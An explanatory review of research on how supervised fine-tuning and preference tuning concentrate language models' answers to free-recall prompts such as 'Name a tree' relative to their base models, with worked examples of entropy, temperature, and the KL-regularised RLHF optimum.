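# How preference tuning narrows what language models name first, compared with their base models

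## Free recall, salience and the stages of training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text. Companies build chat models in two broad phases. They first train a network to continue text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to answer questions and carry out requests. This second phase changes the model's tone and format, but also which answer it gives when many would do. Asked to "Name a tree", a chat model answers "oak" almost every time, while its base model spreads its answers over oaks, pines, maples and more. Researchers call this concentration on one or a few of many valid answers mode collapse.

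"Name a tree" is a free-recall question because it asks for an example of a category without offering options. (Psychologists also use "free recall" for a memory test in which people repeat a list of words they have studied.) In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions like "Name a tree", and 95% of the tree answers were oak, compared with 31% of first answers among American undergraduates. It is much harder to find out where a favourite came from than to show that it exists, because the original documents, the example answers used in later training and the tastes of human raters can all increase its share of answers.

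### First answers in people

Psychologists have collected answers to this kind of question since the 1950s. In *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, Banks and Connell (2022) gave each category (trees, for example) to 20 people at a British university, who had up to a minute to name aloud as many members as they could. Their counts include how many people named each item at all and how many named it first. Items that a separate group rated as good examples of their category tended to score higher on both counts.

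Human answers depend on who is asked and when. In *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) asked 1,011 Australian adults to name birds, and parrot and eagle most often came first. The blue tit, the second most reported bird in the British norms, did not appear on the Australian list, but answers for precious stones hardly differed between the two countries.

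Anthropologists turn lists like these into a score for salience. The reasoning, in *Assessing attention towards plants*, is that an item which many people mention, and mention early, probably holds a more prominent place in memory. One formula, which *The ethnoprimatology of the Maijuna of the Peruvian Amazon* applies to the animals that 50 members of an Amazonian community listed, gives an item in position *p* of a list of length *L* the score

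(1 + *L* − *p*) / *L*

and gives it zero if the respondent leaves it out. The item's salience is its average score over all respondents. Now suppose that the question allows only one answer. Then *L* and *p* both equal 1, every item that a respondent names scores 1, and the average is just the share of respondents who named it. Salience here has that simple sense: how readily an item comes up unprompted, measured by its share of first answers.

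Survey researchers care about salience because a list of options changes what people say. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021), 58% picked the economy when it was among five options, but only 35% volunteered it when there were none. In *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) favour open questions for measuring attention because there are no options to draw attention to some topics. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested by experiment whether open answers reflect respondents' important concerns and found that, on balance, they do.

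Frequency only partly determines what people name first. *Information Retrieval during Free Listing Is Biased by Memory* reports that when members of a Brazilian community listed medicinal plants, recent use and personal memories influenced the order of their lists. Value judgements also affect first answers. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked people for the first number that came to mind for 40 everyday quantities, such as hours of television in a day, and asked other people for the average or the ideal amount. For 29 of the 40 quantities, the first number lay on the ideal side of the average. In a second experiment, they invented a hobby and controlled both how common and how healthy each amount of it was. A model that multiplied commonness by goodness fitted the first answers better than one that added them, which suggests that an amount has to be both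 common and good before it readily comes to mind.

### Knowledge, first answers and trained preferences

When a chat model is asked to name a tree and answers "oak", the answer might be evidence of what the model has learned, which tree comes up first, or which answers its developers trained it to give. These can easily differ.

Narrow answers are poor evidence of narrow knowledge, where knowledge means whatever a model can produce or describe correctly when a question calls for it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports experiments with prompts that asked for an even spread over several options. The models could describe the right distribution, but more than 94% of calls produced the same option.

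The word a model names first depends as much on the prompt as on the model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the probability of Qwen, a Chinese model family, answering "apple" was 97% for "Name a word", 21% for "Say a word" and 2.4% for "Pick a random word". For "Name a word", the most likely answer from Meta's Llama was "Cloud", at 18%, while "apple" had a probability of 0.01%.

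Preference is the hardest of the three to isolate. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) repeated the first-number experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the answer fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories. They attributed this to values the model had learnt in pretraining, but a habit of naming small numbers could also explain it. The average answer was between 2 and 6 in 32 of the 36 categories, whatever the quantity. For daily calories it was 3.7, although the model's own estimate of the average was 2,400. For most of these quantities, such as lies, parking tickets and minutes late, the ideal is below the average, so a habit of naming small numbers would count as a lean towards the ideal. The researchers also tested only the finished chat model, so they could not have told whether a value came from pretraining or later training.

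### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds the token to the text and repeats. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes this loop similarly. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

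The recall distribution of a free-recall question is the set of probabilities of all its possible answers. Suppose a model answers "Name a tree" with oak half the time, maple a quarter of the time, and pine and birch an eighth of the time each. The modal answer, the most frequent one, is oak, and its probability, the modal share, is 50%.

Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is. For answers with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, in bits. Here it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely trees would give 2 bits, and a model certain to answer "oak" would give zero. In *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024) fed people's lists of animals to Llama 2 Chat, an early chat model, and computed the entropy of its prediction for the next animal. Entropy rose where people had jumped from one group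 of animals to another, which is where the next animal is hardest to guess.

Temperature is a setting that the user of a model can often change at the moment of sampling. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. Lower values favour the leading answer and higher values flatten the distribution, while at zero the software always takes the most probable token. For the invented case, treating each tree as a single token:

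| Answer | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 100% | 73% | 50% | 37% |
| Maple | 0% | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| Pine | 0% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Birch | 0% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 1.19 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Oak stays more likely than maple at any temperature above zero, and a high temperature does not always restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports gaps between options of more than 14 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds above a million to one. Doubling the temperature halves a 14-nat gap, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

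### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a pretrained model with one that had further training, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. The model with further training, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

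All training after pretraining goes by the name of post-training. Lambert divides it into three kinds.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, trains the model on example prompts and answers. It still uses next-token prediction, so the model learns to reproduce the particular words in the examples. If the examples favour certain words, the model can learn to favour them too, along with learning the format.

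Preference tuning trains a model towards the whole responses that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between answers, train a separate reward model to predict which answer raters would choose, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods make some answers more likely and others less likely, and both normally keep the model close to its starting point, so tuning reweights what the model already produced.

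Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards replaces the raters with a program. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes how the model generates answers, the program checks them, and the resulting rewards update the model. This method suits mathematics and code. The prompt "Name a tree" has hundreds of correct answers, so checking for correctness would not directly favor oak over elm, though training on other tasks could still change how often the model names each.

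Measuring how each training stage changes a recall distribution requires copies of the model from before and after that stage. Many developers do not publish these; Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no released base model. Olmo 3 is useful because its developers released every checkpoint, or saved copy of the model during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also describes a "midtraining" stage after the main pretraining run, which used another 100 billion tokens. The developers deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in this stage to prepare the model for post-training. The resulting model still counts as the base model, although it has already seen some text in the style of an assistant.

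### Three histories of a dominant answer

Suppose that a chat model gives one tree 90% of the time. Its base model may have favoured that tree all along, in which case post-training has only exaggerated an existing lead. This is sharpening: answers that the base model already favoured gain probability, and their order stays the same. Lowering the temperature does exactly this, with no training at all. Reordering puts a different answer on top, one that was already available in the base model but was not its favourite. Insertion makes common an answer that the base model practically never gave. The invented trees can illustrate all three, with baobab as the newcomer:

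| Answer | Base model | After sharpening | After reordering | After insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 50% | 90% | 6% | 6% |
| Maple | 25% | 6% | 90% | 2% |
| Pine | 12.5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Birch | 12.5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Baobab | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 90% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.75 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The modal share is 90% in each tuned column, and the entropy is nearly the same. Measuring only how narrow the chat model had become would therefore not distinguish the histories.

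There is evidence for at least two of these mechanisms, sharpening and insertion. Parikh took the handful of answers to each question that were most popular across the 105 models and checked how several base models ranked them. The base models already put the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, as we would expect from sharpening. In one model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the result for "Pick a word" looks much more like insertion. The base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. The word was rare in the base model's answers but not necessarily absent, since a true rate of 1% could easily produce no hits in 199 attempts.

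The difference matters to anyone who uses a chat model to study its pretraining corpus. Suppose a researcher asks the model to name a scientist a thousand times and treats the counts as a measure of how prominent each scientist is in the corpus. If post-training only sharpened the distribution, the top name is right, but its share is inflated. If post-training reordered the names, the top name was available from the corpus but should not rank first. Insertion is worse, because the top name then reflects the fine-tuning examples or the reward and provides almost no evidence about the corpus.

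Sharpening does not quite support the researcher's view either, if "picture of the corpus" means a count of words. A base model predicts what follows a particular prompt, and the trees people name when asked may not be the ones they write about most. In Parikh's survey, the models' most popular answer was also the one most common in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. That comparison used a general word-frequency list and mostly chat models, so it cannot show what any one base model learned from its own corpus. But people's answers show the same mismatch. When Heineman and colleagues used Wikipedia counts to estimate how typical each animal was, "human" came out far ahead of every other animal, though only 9% of the people in their data had listed it.

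## How much tuning narrows answers, and when it does not

Parikh's 95% figure for oak comes from chat models, and only a comparison with their base models can show how much of that concentration arose after pretraining. Researchers have run such comparisons since 2022, and their estimates range from a tenfold drop in the number of options to no detectable drop. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from what each researcher counted as a different answer.

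### The 2022 observation and its mistaken cause

The discussion began with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which a researcher writing as Janus asked OpenAI's models for a random integer between 0 and 100 and looked at the probability of each number. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. A tuned model, text-davinci-002, strongly favoured 97. When the request was reworded, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and about 70%. Janus took the term "mode collapse" from a common fault of GANs, an older kind of generative model.

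This narrowing did not look like a simple drop in temperature. A lower temperature would have kept davinci's most likely answers in the same order, but their order in text-davinci-002 seemed unrelated. Raising the temperature did not restore variety either when Janus tried it with the question "are bugs real?", to which text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer. At a temperature of 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the answers became more varied. The evidence about order is weaker than it looks, though, because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci.

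Janus also wrongly attributed the odd behaviour to RLHF. The post's original title gave RLHF as the cause, and Janus had discussed the behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that raters had scored highly. Janus added a correction and left the observations unchanged.

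Researchers at Conjecture, where Janus had done the original work, then tested text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF. Their post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that this model did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The researchers said this was to be expected because RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how much entropy the model can lose, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

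The test used only four prompts, and two of them imitated a Python session and a command line. Janus had already found that a Python prompt gave text-davinci-002 a fairly flat distribution, so those two were unlikely to show a collapse. One commenter objected that next-token entropy would miss some kinds of narrowing, since a tuned model could have many possible next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding party.

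In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) tuned a series of models in a controlled setup and measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of finished outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected the two differently, so neither measurement can replace the other.

The effect of RLHF also depends on the task. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, RLHF made summaries less varied, both within and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following. Because the baseline had already been fine-tuned, the comparison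 doesn't measure any variety lost before RLHF.

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different perspectives.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, returned to random numbers with properly matched models. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with four tuned versions of each size: Meta's Llama-Instruct and three stages of a recipe called Tülu 3. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers, and discarded the invalid ones, which were a small fraction for every model.

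Random numbers make a good test because we know the right distribution, in which each of the eleven numbers comes up equally often. The base models' answers were not quite even, and 7 was the most common. The tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from even on a chi-squared measure, which sums the squared gaps between actual and expected counts after dividing each by the expected count. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, which fits sharpening because 7 was already the base model's most common answer. Janus's numbers, by contrast, had looked more like reordering.

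Much of the unevenness went away when the models had their earlier answers in context. West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once and computed the same measure, where a lower score means more even answers. At 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 29.2, the Tülu models between 18.3 and 22.9, and Llama-Instruct 43.6. The tuned models' sequences still weren't random, because they most often contained no repeats, while a truly random sequence of this kind most often contains three, as the base model's did. A model that names oak every time in separate conversations may therefore still produce a varied list of ten trees.

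Predictability puts a player at a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had each model play rock paper scissors against a program that knew the model's probabilities and played the best reply to its most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and Llama-Instruct's was 50 points higher. In a hide-and-seek game, a player who chose hiding places evenly would finish 71 points ahead. The base model finished 51 points ahead, and Llama-Instruct finished 38 points behind.

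They also held small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems per topic from each of three models, and collected 720 pairwise judgements. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This is weaker evidence of narrowing than the random numbers are, because a winning poem is little evidence of how much a model's poems differ from one another. But the results suggest that a model trained towards what raters prefer would gain little by being original.

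### First tokens and whole answers

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports the largest figure in this literature. It measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing among. The branching factor is 2 raised to the average entropy, in bits, over the tokens of an output. The invented tree distribution with 1.75 bits of entropy has a branching factor of 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so it is as uncertain as an even choice among about 3.4 trees.

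Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at a temperature of 1, excluding the least likely tokens, which together made up 10% of the probability. At the start of an output, tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits to about 0.3. Over whole outputs, the reduction was smaller, between twofold and fivefold. Among the model families they tested, the reduction was smallest in Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

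The tenfold figure applies to a free-recall prompt such as "Name a tree" only if the tuned model's first token is the tree. Chat models often open with a stock phrase such as "Sure", and then the first token shows only how the model begins its answer. Yang and colleagues think that such openings account for much of the narrowing. They had a large base model write answers and, wherever it was unsure of the next word, inserted a word from a small tuned model. Most of the insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor fell afterwards. In their view, the narrow continuations already exist in the base model, and tuning mostly steers the text towards them.

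The branching factor of base models also tends to fall as an output gets longer, because each new token depends on more text that the model has already written. When Yang and colleagues replaced that text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both base and tuned models. A fair comparison between the two therefore has to measure them at the same point in the output.

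Tuning also removes little variety when the prompt allows little to begin with. On science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for its tuned version, though the low temperature had already narrowed both models' output.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, counted whole answers instead. Liu put 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Each model answered each question ten times. A program then grouped the answers by spelling, putting two together if they shared at least 40% of the two-character sequences found in either. The base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned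 one.

Other models lost far less. Liu ran the same test on two more families with published base models:

| Base model | Tuned model | Groups before tuning | Groups after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B Instruct | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | 9.28 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 8B | 9.46 | 9.31 |

The change in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance. Yet West and Potts found that the model in that row picked random numbers far less evenly than its base model did. The same training therefore left its answers almost as varied as before on one test and much narrower on another.

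The most likely explanation is that the same answer can be worded in more ways when it is a sentence than when it is a number. If a tuned model makes the same claim in ten different ways, a program that compares spelling will count up to ten answers. Length also has a strong effect, because longer answers leave more room for the wording to vary. When Liu raised the tuned Qwen model's limit from 40 tokens to 200 on 50 of the questions, the average number of groups rose from 3.0 to 8.3. On the full set of 790 questions, the tuned model gave essentially one answer to 40% of them when answers were grouped by spelling, and to 79% when a second program compared their meanings.

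The answer to "Name a tree" is usually one word, which leaves little wording to vary, so the random-number results are probably a better guide to free recall than the sentence counts are. Liu's results are still a good reason not to apply a figure from one model family to another.

### Model size and the variety of the training data

Larger base models seem to give more varied answers, as one might expect, since they have learned more. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, write stories that began "Once upon a time". A separate language model labelled eight features of each story with single words, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The researchers computed the entropy of the labels for each feature and averaged the results,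 so rewording a story would not by itself make it count as different.

With increasing model size, stories from base models became more varied and those from tuned models less varied, so the gap between them grew. Springer and colleagues credit NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark, with finding this pattern first. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm before writing, or to write several different stories in one conversation, restored some variety but did not close the gap.

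They also trained three small models. In the largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average entropy from 8.56 to 6.88, a drop of 1.68. The drop was 1.38 in the smallest model and 1.83 in the middle one, so it did not grow steadily with model size over this narrow range.

Their explanation is that larger models copy the fine-tuning data more closely, including its lack of variety. To test whether a model copies that lack of variety, they built fine-tuning sets of about 200,000 short stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and trained the same 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote about fewer topics when its training stories covered fewer. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models, which differ in many ways at once.

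Supervised fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its training data, whether that variety is high or low. This explains two seemingly contradictory findings. Springer and colleagues found that in ordinary post-training, more fine-tuning examples made a model's output less varied. Skobelev and colleagues found that variety approached the human level with enough fine-tuning examples, which in their case were answers from many different people.

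### Comparisons with people

A model can be narrower than its base and still be more varied than people are. Both comparisons can use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, or the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. For the invented trees, it is 0.34 in the base model and 0.81 after sharpening. To compare models with people, Skobelev and colleagues divided a model's collision probability by that of a human population. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied than they are.

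Four small models first answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning on human answers worsened its ratio, to as much as 2.2 on one survey, before more data brought it back down. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

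Programming gave a different result. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the structure of the programs with that of solutions people had submitted. The two models from Google's Gemma family were too uniform, but the two Qwen models were more varied than people, with the lowest ratio at 0.74. Chat models are therefore not always too narrow. The result doesn't show what tuning does to a base model, because all four starting models, which Skobelev and colleagues call base models, had already been through instruction tuning.

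People differ in consistent ways, so a model can match the overall spread of human answers without matching human variety. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) separates the two. In an earlier experiment, people had twice picked the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk". One person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of two different people, so people did hold different associations. A model at a high temperature could produce equally scattered colours even if every simulated person drew from the same distribution.

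Murthy and colleagues asked models to give a colour for each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. To vary the simulated people, they raised the temperature or described a person's age, home town and occupation in the prompt. In a second task, models judged which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. No model came near human diversity on these tasks, and preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts. Only one of the five pairs, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, included a pretrained base model. The other four compared instruction-tuned models with preference-tuned ones, so most of this evidence concerns the effect of preference tuning after instruction tuning.

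### Discarding bad answers and losing valid ones

Given "Name a tree", a base model may continue with "Name a flower" or part of a school worksheet instead of naming one. Such continuations raise the entropy but don't help someone who wants the name of a tree. Some of the measured loss of variety could therefore be an improvement.

Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only outputs that met a quality threshold. On that count, preference-tuned models came out as more diverse. This seems to contradict most of the results above, but both can be true of the same model. Suppose that a base model names a tree 60% of the time and otherwise produces one of 40 different useless continuations, each with a probability of 1%. One kind of tuning might remove only the useless text. Another might also concentrate the remaining answers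 on oak:

| Answer | Base model | Only bad answers removed | Valid answers lost as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Maple | 15% | 25% | 6% |
| Pine | 7.5% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Birch | 7.5% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Not a tree | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy of all answers (bits) | 4.15 | 1.75 | 0.61 |
| Entropy among trees only (bits) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.61 |
| Average number of different trees in ten draws | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

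The entropy of all answers falls by more than half in the middle column, although the model is no less likely to say "birch" when it names a tree. The last row changes in the opposite direction because a model that always gives a usable answer has more chances to name a new tree in ten draws. It therefore appears more diverse than its base, even though their preferences among trees are identical.

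Counting different good answers can hide a real loss of variety. If the base model had named a tree only one time in twenty, it would have produced about 0.5 different trees in ten draws, compared with 1.8 from the tuned model that says "oak" 90% of the time. That comparison is useful to someone who wants ten usable ideas, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether tuning changed which tree comes first. The better measure for that question is the entropy among trees only, reported together with the share of answers that were trees.

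The studies above differ in how well they deal with this problem. West and Potts removed invalid numbers before comparing distributions, so their tuned models did lose valid answers. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the base models' outputs are poor or off topic, so part of their gap may be bad output that tuning rightly removed. Skobelev and colleagues compared accepted human programs with model programs that only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety in the Qwen models could come from wrong solutions.

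It is often unclear whether varied answers to Liu's questions are desirable. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model answered ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. This is correct, so more varied answers would have been worse. Liu looked through the base model's answers and judged them meaningful, but a meaningful answer to a question about a misconception can still be false.

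Checking validity is easy for trees and numbers but much harder for stories and poems, where someone has to decide what counts as good enough. If the judge prefers familiar writing, a quality threshold will throw out good but unusual work, and models that write in the familiar style will look better than they should.

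## Why training on preferences concentrates answers

Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers even when every part works as intended. Developers train the model to maximise a particular quantity, and for a question with a short list of answers, we can calculate exactly which recall distribution maximises it.

### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score. If training maximised only the average score, the best model would give the highest-scoring answer every time, because sometimes giving a lower-scoring one would reduce the average. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this would be true even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

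The penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this. Developers usually measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives an answer with probability *b* and the tuned model gives it with probability *t*, the divergence is the sum, over all answers, of

*t* × ln(*t* / *b*)

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the starting model names oak with probability 0.40, maple 0.25, pine 0.20, willow 0.10 and baobab 0.05. A tuned model that always produced "oak" would have a divergence of ln(1/0.40), or 0.92. One that always produced "baobab" would have a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.00, because the starting model rarely produced that answer.

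The full objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, which several earlier papers had also used. They first write the objective as a single sum over answers of *t* × (*r* − β ln(*t*/*b*)). The reward *r* is the same as β ln(exp(*r*/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm. The objective is then −β times the sum of

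*t* × ln(*t* / (*b* × exp(*r*/β)))

This would be a KL divergence between the tuned model and the numbers *b* × exp(*r*/β), except that those numbers do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, solves that problem and adds only a constant to the objective. No choice of tuned model affects the constant, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which means that the tuned model matches the rescaled numbers exactly:

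*t* = *b* × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

The optimum therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every answer's weight and *Z* by the same factor, which cancels.

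### From a slight preference to a dominant answer

When we compare two answers, *Z* cancels. The ratio of their tuned probabilities is

(*b*₁ / *b*₂) × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂) / β)

The size of a reward gap has a concrete meaning in the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which RLHF and DPO commonly use. In that model, raters choose the first answer over the second with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so a gap of 0.2 means that they choose it 55% of the time. Suppose that the starting model names only oak and elm, equally often, and that raters choose oak over elm 55% of the time:

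| β | Odds of oak over elm after tuning | Share of oak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 485 million to 1 | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the tuned model names oak exactly as often as raters choose it. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarising posts and 0.1 by default elsewhere. At 0.1, if raters choose oak 55% of the time, the tuned model names it 88% of the time.

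The raters may not agree with one another. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) raises the concern that developers pool judgements from many people, so a small reward gap may reflect only a slight majority. Training can turn that majority into a strong preference for one view. A gap of 0.2 could come from raters who all find oak slightly better, or from 55% who always choose oak and 45% who always choose elm, and the tuned model would be the same in both cases.

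The KL penalty preserves some variety, but how much depends on how large β is relative to the reward gaps.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Preference tuning can make "oak" a more likely answer even if no rater has an opinion about trees. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. This fits older findings in psychology that people like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and find text truer and better when it is easy to process.

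Base models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by the logarithm of its probability under a base model. They then split the reward into two parts:

*r* = true usefulness + α ln *b*

Here α is the strength of the bias. (Their version has an extra term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Substituting this into the solution gives a factor of exp(α ln *b* / β), which is just *b* raised to the power α/β. Multiplied by the *b* that was already there, it gives

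*t* proportional to *b*^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

If every tree is an equally useful answer, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common. This sharpening has the same effect as dividing the sampling temperature by 1 + α/β.

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then computed each response's per-token probability under two large base models and fitted a regression to predict which response was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error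 of 0.07. When one response was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher. A second regression, which used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the other one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset.

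The regression is good evidence that typical responses win more often, but weaker evidence that raters prefer them *because* they are typical. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or relevance, and a confusing response is likely to be both less helpful and less probable.

The HelpSteer experiment also does not show how much typicality bias would sharpen the answers to "Name a tree". The regression used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a one-token answer the two are equal. If α = 0.57 applied to such answers and β were 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 and oak would rise from 40% to 95%. But for a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With that weight, the exponent would be about 1.06 and oak would rise only to 41%. The raters were not comparing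 single words, so the experiment cannot show which figure is closer.

### Two tuned distributions from one starting point

Typicality bias is only one possible reason for some trees to get a higher reward than others. The table compares two kinds of reward applied to the starting distribution above. In the first, all trees are equally useful, but typicality bias makes the exponent 3, which requires α to be twice β. In the second, there is no typicality bias, and only baobab gets a bonus, of 3β.

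| Answer | Starting model | Exponent of 3 | Bonus of 3β for baobab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Maple | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Pine | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Willow | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Baobab | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.04 | 1.18 | 1.90 |

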